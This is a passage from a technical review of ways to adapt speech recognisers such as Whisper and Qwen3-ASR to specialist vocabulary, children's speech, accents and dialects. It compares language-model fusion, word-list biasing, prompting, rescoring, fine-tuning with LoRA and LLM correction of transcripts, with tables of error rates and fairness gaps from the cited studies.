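A simpler way to estimate an LLM decoder's prior is to run the decoder without audio. Schmitt and colleagues did this and combined the resulting text-only score with the decoder's normal score and a CTC output's score. With the largest LLM, WER on their main test fell from 6.05% to 5.89%. They used the text-only score as an additional language model and did not test subtracting it in a new field. They also never trained the decoder to work without audio, so the text-only score may be a poor estimate of the decoder's prior when audio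 is present.

Their main comparison was between a language model kept separate from the recogniser and one built into it. On speech like the training data, a CTC recogniser with a separate 7-billion-parameter LLM had a WER of 5.73%, against 6.13% when the same LLM served as the decoder. On a public set of eight tests, most of them from other sources, an integrated decoder did better on average, at 10.3% against 11.1% for fusion with a separate LLM. However, the separate LLM had learned from transcripts of the training collection. The advantage of a separate model is that engineers can replace it with one that suits the new field, but this comparison did not test such a replacement.

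### Supplying a list of words

Often the problem is limited to a few dozen names or terms. Contextual biasing lets a user supply these words, and the recogniser favours them when the audio gives some support. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared two ways of adding this to Whisper. One adds layers to the decoder that select the most relevant entry on the list, or none if none is relevant. The other turns every entry into an extra token, so the decoder can output a long name in one step instead of assembling it from fragments. In both cases they trained only the new parts, and the user can then change the list without further training.

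They also tested three LLM-based recognisers that accept the list as part of a text prompt. The table shows error rates on rare words in YouTube recordings. Distractors are listed words that the speaker did not say.

| System | No list | Only the right words | Plus 100 distractors | Plus 250 distractors | Plus 250, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, looks up one entry | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% | – |
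| Whisper, entries as tokens | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 56.8% | 24.5% | 41.3% | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 51.6% | 5.1% | 20.9% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| VibeVoice-ASR 9B | 60.2% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

These are some of the largest gains from any method here. With entries as tokens, Whisper's error rate fell by 88% on the rare words and stayed at about 5% on other words. But nobody knows in advance exactly which rare words a recording contains, so the columns with distractors are closer to real use. With distractors, the prompted LLMs lost much of their advantage. They also did better when a word came near the start of the prompt, so the researchers sorted every list alphabetically to keep the comparison fair.

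Longer lists also lead a recogniser to insert words that nobody said. In a test on earnings calls, Huber and Waibel gave the version that uses entries as tokens a list of 250 words, none of which occurred in the recording. Its overall WER rose from 13.5% to 16.0%, and most of the additional errors were insertions of listed words. The WER of the version that looks up one entry rose only to 14.3%. A clinic that loads its entire drug catalogue into such a system is therefore likely to get transcripts containing drugs the doctor never mentioned.

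Shortening the list before adding it to the prompt helps. For the last column of the table, the researchers had Qwen3-Omni judge whether each listed word occurred in the recording. This removed nearly all the distractors but also about 6% of the right words, and it required a separate pass over the audio for every word. *CLAR* (2026) describes a search for likely entries that needs less computation. On Chinese recordings with names that the recogniser usually missed, wrong entries from the search raised the error rate on the other characters from 0.76% to 1.03%. Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, combined a similar search with further training that rewarded the LLM for accuracy on both the listed words and the whole sentence. This reduced errors on the listed words without making general recognition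 worse.

A list works only if the recogniser can connect the spelling of an entry with its sound. Whisper wrote "Lodea" for "Lottia" even with "Lottia" on the list. Huber and Waibel (2025) let users correct such an error once. The system compares later audio with the wrong spelling, "Lodea", which resembles what the network produces from the sound. When they match, it prints "Lottia".

The test used 94 words that list-based biasing repeatedly got wrong, with an error rate of 82.8%. One correction per word, taken from a different recording, lowered the rate to 30.6%. An ordinary search-and-replace on the finished transcript lowered it only to 46.2%, because the recogniser often misspells the same name in different ways. Using both methods lowered it to 24.5%.

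The method cannot recover a word that the recogniser left out, and it becomes risky when the wrong word is common. For example, a user who corrects "PayPal" to "PIPOW" may later find "PIPOW" in the transcript of a conversation about online payments. Huber and Waibel suggest limiting such corrections to the current session.

*Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) addresses the spelling problem by giving the LLM a similar-sounding common word next to each listed word as a pronunciation hint. Choosing hints by matching vowels gave the lowest error rate with a short list, but not when the list contained more irrelevant words, possibly because those words received hints similar to those of the right words.

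### Prompting the recogniser

A prompt can also be ordinary text. An LLM-based recogniser can use a description of the topic to choose between words that sound alike. For example, a mention of eastern Asia can help it output "Far East" rather than "forest". Whisper is more limited because it treats a prompt as the text that came just before the recording, and tends to continue in the same style.

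*Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* used that tendency to make Whisper keep children's reading mistakes in its transcripts. The researchers inserted invented mistakes into a text, so that "het is zondag" ("it is Sunday") became "h het it is zon zondag", and gave Whisper the result as a prompt. They tested this on about two hours of reading by 71 Dutch pupils. The last column gives the F1 score for detecting the children's mistakes from the transcripts, which combines the share of reported mistakes that were real with the share of real mistakes found. A perfect score is 1.

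| Prompt | WER, large-v2 | WER, large-v3 | Mistake detection, large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 9.3% | 0.39 |
| The story being read, one invented mistake per ten words | 13.1% | 9.7% | 0.36 |
| The story being read, one per word | 11.3% | 9.8% | 0.58 |
| Unrelated sentences, three per word | 8.1% | 8.9% | 0.61 |

Whisper's transcripts got worse when it was given the text of the story a child was about to read, but improved when it was given unrelated sentences full of mistakes. The researchers think Whisper used the story as a spelling guide, and it sometimes copied mistakes they had invented, writing "lekkke" for "lekke". Unrelated text could convey the style of a hesitant reader without suggesting particular words.

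The best prompt also had side effects. Among the most frequent substitutions, those in which Whisper wrongly added or dropped a letter such as "n" or "t" rose from 7 to 47. Prompts also caused more hallucinations, especially with large-v3. The researchers therefore discarded any transcript more than 20% longer or 5% shorter than the story and used the unprompted one instead. This rule replaced most of large-v3's prompted transcripts, which is why its error rates vary so little. It also requires knowing the transcript's expected length, which is possible in a reading test but not in conversation.

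### Choosing among finished candidates

In rescoring, the recogniser searches as usual and produces several complete transcripts, and a language model then helps to choose one. This takes little compute because the language model runs only once, at the end, but it cannot restore a word that is missing from every transcript. Even a medical language model cannot recover "ileus" if the search has already dropped it. That limit probably explains why rescoring reduced errors less than fusion did on earnings calls, with an error rate of 9.8% against 9.1% for fusion.

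Southwell and colleagues, who used rescoring for children's speech, combined three quantities in the score for a transcript y of audio x:

s = α × log P(y|x) / length of y + β × log P_LM(y) − γ × (words per second − 3.5)²

The last term penalises transcripts that imply an unnatural speaking rate, such as repetition loops, which contain too many words for the time available, and transcripts with many words missing. In this formula, α weights the recogniser's own score, not an internal language model.

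With GPT-2 as the language model, the method lowered Whisper's WER by 1.4 percentage points on recordings of children talking to a science tutor, 3.5 on small-group tutoring and 1.9 on noisy classroom recordings. The larger Llama 2 did no better overall. An earlier method that corrects for transcript length lowered WER by 2.2 points on the small-group tutoring and 1.6 on the classroom recordings, but raised it by 0.7 on the science tutor recordings. Southwell and colleagues don't report results for the speaking-rate term alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model.

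The tuned weights suggest that the language model had only a small role on the science and tutoring recordings. Because the formula divides only the recogniser's score by length, the language model's relative weight is β times the length, divided by α. For a transcript of 20 tokens, this is 0.06 on the science recordings and 0.18 on the tutoring recordings. On the classroom recordings, where utterances are short, it is about 1.5 for a transcript of five tokens, so the language model had a large role there. Even so, the method often failed to pick the best candidate on the list.

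### Why jargon benefits more than unfamiliar pronunciation

The formula for replacing a prior assumes that P(X|W), how given words sound, is the same in the new setting as in the training data. This is roughly true of a surgeon with a familiar accent. The sound of "ileus" already favours the right word, and the recogniser fails only because its prior is wrong, so replacing the prior removes the cause of the error.

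For a young child or a speaker with an unfamiliar accent, P(X|W) is itself wrong. A stronger language model can correct some of the resulting errors, such as "lake" for a Newcastle speaker's "like", but not where both words fit the sentence. Replacing "lake" with "like" every time, as one would replace "Lodea" with "Lottia", would create errors in sentences about real lakes. Help from a language model can also be unreliable. In Pandey and colleagues' results for accents of the British Isles, fusion with subtraction more than halved the error rate of one version of Whisper but doubled that of another.

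Dialect words and grammar are closer to jargon, because the speaker may pronounce them clearly while the prior makes them unlikely. In the invented "I be in my office" example, the audio favoured "I be" over "I'll be" by 3 to 1, but the prior favoured "I'll be" by 60 to 1. Suppose a language model trained on transcripts of African American English favours "I be" by 2 to 1. If λ and α are equal, the recogniser keeps "I be" only when both exceed about 0.63, roughly three times the weight that was enough for "ileus". Most of the correction comes from subtracting the old prior, so it depends on a good estimate of the internal model. The new model must also be trained on text that preserves the dialect's grammar, which is far harder to find than medical notes.

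## Retraining the recogniser on the speech it gets wrong

Fine-tuning continues the recogniser's training on recordings from the target group or field. It can change how the recogniser represents sounds as well as its word prior, so it can help when the encoder misrepresents a child's vowels or an unfamiliar accent, a problem that a new language model can do little to fix. Fine-tuning usually needs recordings with correct transcripts, which are much harder to collect than text.

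### What fine-tuning changes

Like the original training, fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to make the correct tokens more probable. Adjusting the encoder changes how it represents sounds, so it may come to represent a five-year-old's "r" more like an adult's. Adjusting the decoder can change its prior (which words it expects), how it uses the encoder's output, or both.

In the invented example of the clinician who dictates "ileus", the audio favours the right word by 20 to 1 and the prior favours "alias" by 100 to 1. Fine-tuning could raise the acoustic odds to 150 to 1, or cut the prior's odds to 15 to 1. Either change alone would correct the transcript, so researchers can't tell from a lower WER which one happened. They can learn more by training on the right words in other people's voices, or by testing the same kind of speakers on a new subject.

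### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network, about 1.5 billion of them in Whisper large. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the network's matrices:

W_new = W + s × B × A

W is the original matrix and s is a fixed scaling factor. B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be. A square matrix in Whisper large has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or 1,638,400 weights. B and A together have 20,480 weights at rank 8, or 1.25% as many, and 20% as many at rank 128.

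Engineers often choose LoRA to preserve the recogniser's existing abilities. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) used it to adapt Whisper to online Spanish lessons with 15.6 hours of recordings, because full fine-tuning on so little speech could damage Whisper's recognition of English, which students and teachers also speak in these lessons.

But too small a correction can limit the benefit. *Adaptive Fisher-Whitened Cross-Covariance for Low-Resource Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that rank-128 adapters came close to full fine-tuning with under 10 hours of speech, while rank-8 adapters did 2–8% worse than rank-128. Rank-8 adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning on dysarthric speech, which poor muscle control makes hard to understand. According to *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), full fine-tuning on 1.4 hours lowered Whisper's WER on read sentences from 128.4%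 to 15.8%, and 22.5 hours lowered it to 10.7%. Rank-8 adapters trained on the same recordings gave error rates 15% to 39% higher in relative terms. The researchers suggest that the adapters could not represent so large a difference in sound.

### Synthetic speech and real recordings

A team with text but no recordings can have a speech synthesiser read the text aloud and fine-tune the recogniser on the audio. This mainly teaches words, because the synthesiser's voices usually resemble speech the recogniser already handles well. Unlike an external language model, synthetic speech also teaches the recogniser how a new term sounds, which matters for a name like "Lottia" whose spelling Whisper could not connect with its pronunciation. But if the synthesiser mispronounces the term, the recogniser learns the wrong pronunciation.

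A recogniser trained on real recordings learns words and sounds together, including the hesitations, accents and background noise that synthetic speech may lack. Whisper, for example, still needed recordings of Afrikaans-speaking preschoolers even when it was also trained on recordings of an adult reading children's stories.

Mitchell DeHaven added synthetic speech to the training recordings for a prize-winning entry to On Top of Pasketti, a 2026 competition on children's speech. DeHaven had a language model list diagnostic words used by speech therapists, then synthesised them. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz describe this method in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* but give no result for the same recogniser without the synthetic words, so it is unclear how much these words contributed.

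### Kid-Whisper and the recordings behind it

Attia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Kid-Whisper*, fine-tuned Whisper on about 125 hours of children talking to the MyST science tutor. They trained another version on the same recordings plus 35 hours of children reading prompts from OGI Kids. The table shows word error rates for the medium English version:

| Fine-tuned on | MyST | OGI Kids, prompts | OGI Kids, free speech | Adult audiobooks |
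|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% | 18.6% | 31.9% | 3.0% |
| MyST | 8.9% | 47.9% | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| MyST and OGI prompts | 8.9% | 2.4% | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Training on MyST alone made Whisper much worse at the OGI prompts, many of which are single words or strings of digits. Attia and colleagues blame the lack of context in these prompts. Their data preparation may also have contributed. They removed MyST recordings of one or two words and joined short ones into stretches of nearly 30 seconds, which left Whisper with long explanations and few isolated words to train on.

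The drop to 2.4% after training on OGI prompts probably came largely from learning the prompts' wording. All the children read from the same list of 319 prompts, so the recogniser had already learned most of the test sentences. The improvement on free speech is better evidence that it learned how children's speech sounds, since the prompts contain little of what children say about their toys or favourite films. But each free-speech recording begins with the child reciting the alphabet, which Whisper often skipped. In a 130-word recording, skipping the 26 letters alone gives a WER of 20%. The fine-tuned version skipped them less often, which may account for much of the improvement.

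Some individual errors do appear to come from learned word expectations. When a child ended a sentence about water with "is plain the salt", the original Whisper wrote "is plain dissolved", which is more grammatical but not what the child said. The fine-tuned version kept "the salt". It also kept more false starts, but it still left out "uhm" because the software that standardised the training transcripts had deleted that word.

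Fine-tuning also caused some forgetting, raising WER on adult audiobooks by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Attia and colleagues measured a larger rise, from 3.0% to 8.7%, for an earlier model that Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues had fine-tuned on 55 hours of MyST in *Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition* (2023).

The MyST error rates also depend on which recordings the researchers kept. Some transcripts belonged to the wrong recording, so Attia and colleagues discarded any recording on which Whisper's WER was above 50%. They also removed very short recordings. Together, these steps cut the unadapted large Whisper's WER on the test set from 26.2% to 14.2%. This was a larger drop than the medium version got from fine-tuning. The WER cutoff removed bad transcripts, but it could also have removed the children whose speech Whisper recognised least accurately.

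### Learning from adults in the same room

A later experiment suggests that a recogniser can get better at children's speech without hearing any children during fine-tuning. Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations*, used LoRA to adapt Whisper large-v3 to autism assessments. They trained one version only on the children and another only on the adults, with roughly six hours of speech each:

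| Trained on | WER, children | WER, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.0% | 26.5% |
| Children only | 46.3% | 13.2% |
| Adults only | 46.0% | 13.1% |

Training on the children's recordings helped no more than training on the adults', even for recognising other children, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from learning what children's voices sound like. The researchers suggest that Whisper had adapted to the microphones and rooms. Both versions were also trained on the same transcription style and conversation topics, so learning which words to expect could have contributed too.

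### The Pasketti models

By 2026, developers had much more children's speech. DrivenData assembled more than 500 hours for the competition, and the three best entries for transcribing words all fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Their error rates were 19.4% to 19.8%, less than half those of Whisper and KidWhisper. The winner used LoRA, but a full fine-tune by Shiqi Li won a prize for noisy classrooms, so neither method was clearly better with this much data. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best entries cost only $50 to $250 in computing.

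DrivenData then retrained the winning approaches on more data and released two models. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes pasketti-word as a full fine-tune of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. The other model, pasketti-phonetic, transcribes individual speech sounds. It learned from 116 hours of phonetic transcripts from about 1,700 children, and from another 371 hours with ordinary transcripts through a second output used only in training. The table compares its phone error rate, the equivalent of WER for speech sounds, with that of PhoneticXeus, a leading open model:

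| Age | pasketti-word, WER | pasketti-phonetic, phone error rate | PhoneticXeus, phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 36% | 66% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% | 42% |

Three- and four-year-olds remain much harder to transcribe than older children, but their 31% error rate is lower than the 40–76% that DrivenData had measured for Whisper and KidWhisper on other recordings of children under six.

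The word model's low error rates depend on how the competition's speech was transcribed. Annotators wrote down the words a child meant and ignored mispronunciations and hesitations, so "uh... eye doh-noh" became "I don't know". A recogniser trained on such transcripts learns to standardise pronunciation, so the phonetic model is the better choice for speech screening. The annotators did not correct every error, and one reference transcript keeps the child's "there was a elephant".

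A similar problem arises with adults learning English. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) reports that Whisper large-v3, before fine-tuning, deleted 4.1% of learners' words and substituted 4.2%. The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper under three transcription schemes and concluded that verbatim transcripts need training data that record how each hesitation sounded.

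Flasterstein and colleagues infer from the competition that language context matters about as much as sound for transcribing words. They note that all the word-track winners used a recogniser with an LLM decoder, while such decoders had no clear advantage in the phonetic track. But Qwen3-ASR also has an encoder trained on tens of millions of hours of speech, so its success could be due as much to the encoder as to the decoder.

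The results for speech sounds suggest that acoustic knowledge improved a great deal. Pasketti-phonetic, which does not need to choose words, made 38% to 62% fewer errors than PhoneticXeus, depending on the speaker's age. The two models differ in design, so this is not a before-and-after comparison, and a phonetic model can also learn which sounds tend to follow each other. Still, better word expectations alone could not easily explain so large a difference.

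Even the best competition entries could produce fluent text unrelated to what was said. When one child said "firetruck", the recogniser output "why do not you wear", a WER of 500%. Noise also remained a problem. Kotaro Watanabe, who won the competition, experimented with fine-tuning a transducer called Parakeet using adapters. This lowered its WER from 32.0% to 23.5% on the main test, but only from 56.8% to 56.1% on noisy classroom recordings.

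### Poor transfer between collections

A recogniser can do well on recordings like those it learned from and much worse on others. The Pasketti competition entry that ZFTurbo describes in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* had a word error rate of 10.1% on the developer's own validation recordings and 20.4% on the competition's hidden test set. The third-placed competitor also found a large difference between local and official scores.

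For *CHILDES-Aligned*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of children aged six months to 14 years from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations between children and adults, and used four recognisers to find where each sentence began and ended. To test whether training on this speech transfers to other recordings, they fine-tuned three recognisers on 283 hours of it and tested them on four other collections, including RSR, in which children repeat set sentences.

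| Recogniser | RSR | MyST | OGI Kids | CMU Kids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, before | 25.2% | 12.8% | 69.3% | 16.3% |
| Whisper, after | 21.4% | 11.5% | 24.2% | 18.3% |
| Parakeet, before | 24.7% | 10.5% | 18.3% | 15.2% |
| Parakeet, after | 22.5% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Canary, before | 28.9% | 9.5% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Canary, after | 26.4% | 9.7% | 15.8% | 15.7% |

Zheng and colleagues report an average relative reduction in WER of 19.5% for Whisper, but most of that comes from OGI Kids. The average for the other three collections is about 4%. Before fine-tuning, Whisper had a WER of 69.3% on OGI Kids and Parakeet had only 18.3%, so Whisper's errors probably included long insertions or omissions as well as misheard words.

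Whisper got worse on CMU Kids, in which children read sentences aloud. Jain and colleagues saw the same decline after fine-tuning the medium English Whisper on MyST. The model's WER fell from 28.1% to 11.8% on MyST and from 35.3% to 17.8% on British children, but rose from 14.0% to 15.1% on CMU Kids. They suspect that CMU Kids is noisy. Another possible explanation is that Whisper's original prior suits written sentences better than one adapted to children's conversation, but neither study tested this.

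The CHILDES training set also leaves out some of the speech that is hardest to recognise. Zheng and colleagues transcribed every clip with Qwen3-ASR and discarded those with too many inserted or deleted words compared with the human transcript. This removed badly cut clips, but the researchers acknowledge that it favoured speech that is easy to recognise. Clips in which Qwen3-ASR only replaced one word with another could stay, so the filter may have excluded unclear voices more than unusual vocabulary.

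### Specialist speech in less common languages

Fine-tuning can help with a narrow subject after surprisingly few recordings. *SpeakPay* (2026) describes a version of Whisper adapted with LoRA to spoken payment commands in Nepali:

| Training recordings | WER | Transactions understood correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130.0% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 73.9% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 54.1% | 38.3% |
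| 403 | 43.1% | 33.3% |

Adding the last hundred recordings lowered the word error rate by 11 points, but the system interpreted fewer transactions correctly. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 commands, so the decline would be only three commands and could easily be chance. Whisper recognised so little of this speech at the start that the experiment can't separate the effect of financial words from that of Nepali itself.

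In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-0.6B on about 90,000 recordings of the Bible in three Ghanaian languages, then tested it on speech about adolescent health. The word error rate fell from 109.3% to 64.8% in Ewe, from 106.6% to 95.1% in Twi and from 99.1% to 88.1% in Dagbani. The recogniser had received no health recordings, so the gains must come from learning the languages' sounds and general vocabulary.

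Moore and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of recordings about health. Their tests of older recognisers built for each language only partly support this. WER rose from 53.6% on Bible recordings to 62.2% on health recordings in Twi, and from 60.8% to 64.0% in Ewe, but fell from 74.6% to 56.4% in Dagbani. Each test used only 50 recordings. Missing health terms probably matter, but the high error rates on the Bible show that these recognisers also got much ordinary speech wrong.

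### Accent gaps that change from one training run to the next

During fine-tuning, the software shuffles the recordings and may randomly switch off parts of the network at each step. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different recognisers.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned six versions of the smaller Granite Speech model on 460 hours of audiobooks, each with a different random seed. They trained the projector and LoRA adapters in the decoder but left the encoder unchanged. On new audiobooks, the versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, which has many more accents, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Testing only on audiobooks would not have revealed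 this problem.

The researchers also varied how much the projector compresses the audio. In their earlier comparison of nine recognisers, those with heavier compression tended to have larger accent gaps, but the recognisers also differed in many other ways. This time the researchers changed only the compression level and the seed, testing three of each across nine runs. Compression explained 1% of the variation in the accent gap, and the seed explained 91%. For the gap between ethnic groups, the figures were 8% and 85%. Compression explained most of the variation in the gaps between age groups and between men and women.

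These results weaken the case that compression causes accent gaps, although every run started from a model already trained at one compression level. Starting with an untrained projector failed. The decoder had only its word prior to rely on, so it produced fluent text unrelated to the audio, with a WER above 100%.

With 960 hours of more varied audiobooks, the seed mattered less, but it still affected accent gaps more than compression did. Ginjala and colleagues calculate from the 460-hour runs that, when two recognisers are trained once each, a difference in their ethnic error ratios should be treated as real only if it exceeds 0.77. In the nine-recogniser comparison, the ratios of the smaller Granite model (2.53) and the larger Qwen3-ASR (3.03) differ by only 0.50. The threshold is approximate because it comes from six runs of one model.

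### Who gains from adapters and loses from pruning

A change that lowers error rates for every group can still help some groups more than others. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) connected Whisper's encoder to an LLM and trained the connection on 100 hours of English from Common Voice. Adding LoRA adapters to the LLM lowered WER on Fair-Speech from 21.6% to 17.7%, and every ethnic group improved. But the ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20. If Asian speakers' WER fell by 18%, as the average did, the gap between the two groups stayed at about 13.5 percentage points.

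The encoder did not change during this training, so the gain came from the LLM. The adapters may have improved the LLM's word expectations, helped it interpret the encoder's output, or both.

Kolluri and colleagues then pruned the encoder, removing layers to make the recogniser cheaper to run, and retrained the connection each time. The table shows word error rates on Fair-Speech without LoRA:

| Encoder layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Error gap | Error ratio |
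|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

The LLM stayed the same and everyone read the same prompts, so the extra errors must start with a poorer representation of sound. Removing two layers slightly improved the average, while Black speakers' WER rose by 0.9 points. Kolluri and colleagues found this rise statistically significant, but their test accounts only for chance differences between recordings, and they trained each version with a single seed. In the experiment with Granite, Black speakers' WER varied by 4.68 points between seeds, so a rise of 0.9 points could come from the training run alone.

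The rise of almost 24 points after removing eight layers is much harder to attribute to chance. But pruning did not widen every gap in relative terms. On Common Voice, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the WER of US speakers before and after eight layers were removed.

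## Correcting the finished transcript with a language model

Many commercial speech services return only text, so their customers cannot adjust the search or retrain the network. They can still send the transcript to an LLM and ask it to fix the mistakes.

The recogniser passes its best transcript or several high-scoring candidates to a large language model (LLM), which usually receives no audio. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three candidates for one recording end in "passing", "parcel" and "puzzle", and ChatGPT answers "he grasped the little parcel". Rescoring can only pick from such a list, whereas the LLM can also write words that none of the candidates contain. Engineers either use the LLM as it is or fine-tune it on pairs of faulty and correct transcripts, which teaches it the recogniser's typical mistakes.

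### A second word prior

Let Z be the recogniser's output and y a possible correction. By Bayes' rule,

P(y|Z) is proportional to P(Z|y) × P(y)

P(Z|y) is the probability that the recogniser would output Z if the speaker had said y. P(y) is the LLM's prior probability of y. An LLM does not calculate the two separately, but a good correction has to balance them. The audio affects the correction only through Z, which the recogniser's own word prior has already shaped.

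Two invented sentences illustrate this. In the first, a surgeon says "the patient developed an ileus" and the recogniser writes "alias". Suppose it writes "alias" every time people say "alias" and half the time they say "ileus". In the second, a speaker of African American English says "I be in my office by 7:30", and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Suppose it writes "I be" 30% of the time when people say "I be" and 1% of the time when they say "I'll be".

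| | Surgeon | Dialect speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript before correction | "alias" (wrong) | "I be" (right) |
| Evidence from the transcript | 2 to 1 for "alias" | 30 to 1 for "I be" |
| LLM's word prior | 2,000 to 1 for "ileus" | 60 to 1 for "I'll be" |
| Total | 1,000 to 1 for "ileus" | 2 to 1 for "I'll be" |

The LLM corrects the surgeon's sentence but introduces an error into the other one. If the recogniser turned "I'll be" into "I be" only 0.1% of the time, the transcript would favour "I be" by 300 to 1. The overall odds would then be 5 to 1 for the dialect form, and the LLM would keep it. An LLM without examples of this recogniser's output can only estimate that rate.

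LLMs do seem to have such a prior. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on text from tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English. However, the models were continuing written text. An LLM correcting a transcript has the original words as input, which should make it less likely to change them.

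### When there is something left to correct

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations*, used the MyST science-tutor recordings and 352 sessions from autism assessments of 180 children aged 2 to 13. They fine-tuned Llama models to produce the correct transcript from a recogniser's five best candidates. For the assessments, they trained on recordings from one medical centre and tested on another's. The table shows word error rates before and after correction by the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. WavLM is a speech model they fine-tuned to output letters with CTC.

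| Recogniser | Assessments, children | Assessments, adults | MyST, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 63.7% → 62.7% | 32.2% → 28.1% | 22.3% → 20.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 55.2% → 52.6% | 27.7% → 23.2% | 19.6% → 18.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 55.8% → 53.9% | 28.1% → 22.9% | 20.0% → 18.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo, fine-tuned | 47.0% → 47.5% | 19.5% → 20.6% | 14.3% → 14.4% |
| WavLM, fine-tuned | 88.1% → 72.2% | 47.9% → about 32% | 27.5% → 16.5% |

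The last adult figure follows from the study's overall error rate, because the published one duplicates the MyST result and is probably a misprint.

Correction helped WavLM most. A CTC recogniser that outputs letters makes many spelling mistakes, especially when a child's pronunciation is immature, and an LLM is good at working out which word a misspelling stands for. Whisper already has a strong word prior and rarely misspells. Fine-tuning adapts that prior to the children's conversations, and Whisper's decoder can also use the audio, which the LLM can't. After fine-tuning, the LLM could add little, and its edits introduced slightly more errors than they fixed.

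WavLM with correction still did worse than the fine-tuned Whisper without it. Fine-tuning also helped the turbo model more than correction did. Across all speakers in the assessments, its WER fell from 40.8% to 32.1% with fine-tuning and to 37.1% with correction. Both methods used transcribed recordings from the same collection, so a team that has such recordings and access to the recogniser would do better to fine-tune it.

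Adding earlier turns of the conversation increased errors, although the researchers had expected it to help because young children often echo adults. With the unadapted turbo model, adding the previous utterance raised the corrected WER from 37.1% to 38.1%. With the fine-tuned version, adding three previous utterances raised it from 32.9% to 37.9%. Xu and colleagues blame mistakes in the earlier transcripts. Their training method may have made this worse, because they trained the LLM with correct transcripts of the earlier turns but tested it with the recogniser's versions.

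With the unadapted turbo model, correction also widened the gap between children's and adults' error rates from 27.8 to 30.9 percentage points and raised the ratio between them from 2.0 to 2.3. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated medical consultations. An LLM lowered the WER of Canary-1B, a fairly weak recogniser, from 14.9% to 9.8% on American consultations but only from 24.1% to 21.0% on Nigerian ones. The consultations differed in more than accent, but an LLM has to correct a wrong word using the words around it, and these help less when many of them are also wrong.

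Correction can also make an accurate transcript worse. In the same study, the LLM raised the WER of a stronger recogniser, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 10.2% to 12.9% on the Nigerian consultations. Suppose a corrector repairs 20% of wrong words and spoils 1% of right ones. In 1,000 words with a WER of 20%, it repairs 40 and spoils 8. With a WER of 3%, it repairs 6 and spoils about 10. This corrector spoils more words than it repairs whenever the WER is below about 4.8%, so a corrector that helped with an older recogniser may need to be removed when a more accurate recogniser is introduced.

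### Ruling out memorised sentences

Like an LLM decoder, a corrector may do well on test sentences because it memorised them in training. The risk is greater for small languages because their few public texts appear repeatedly in training data.

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested for this in West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. They fine-tuned a CTC recogniser on Common Voice, whose sentences are publicly available. For a second test, they took 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online, had a native speaker write 100 more, and recorded four men reading them.

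| Method | WER, Common Voice | WER, unpublished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Language model of three-word sequences | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for correction | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Closest of the five candidates to the correct transcript | 9.6% | 18.0% |

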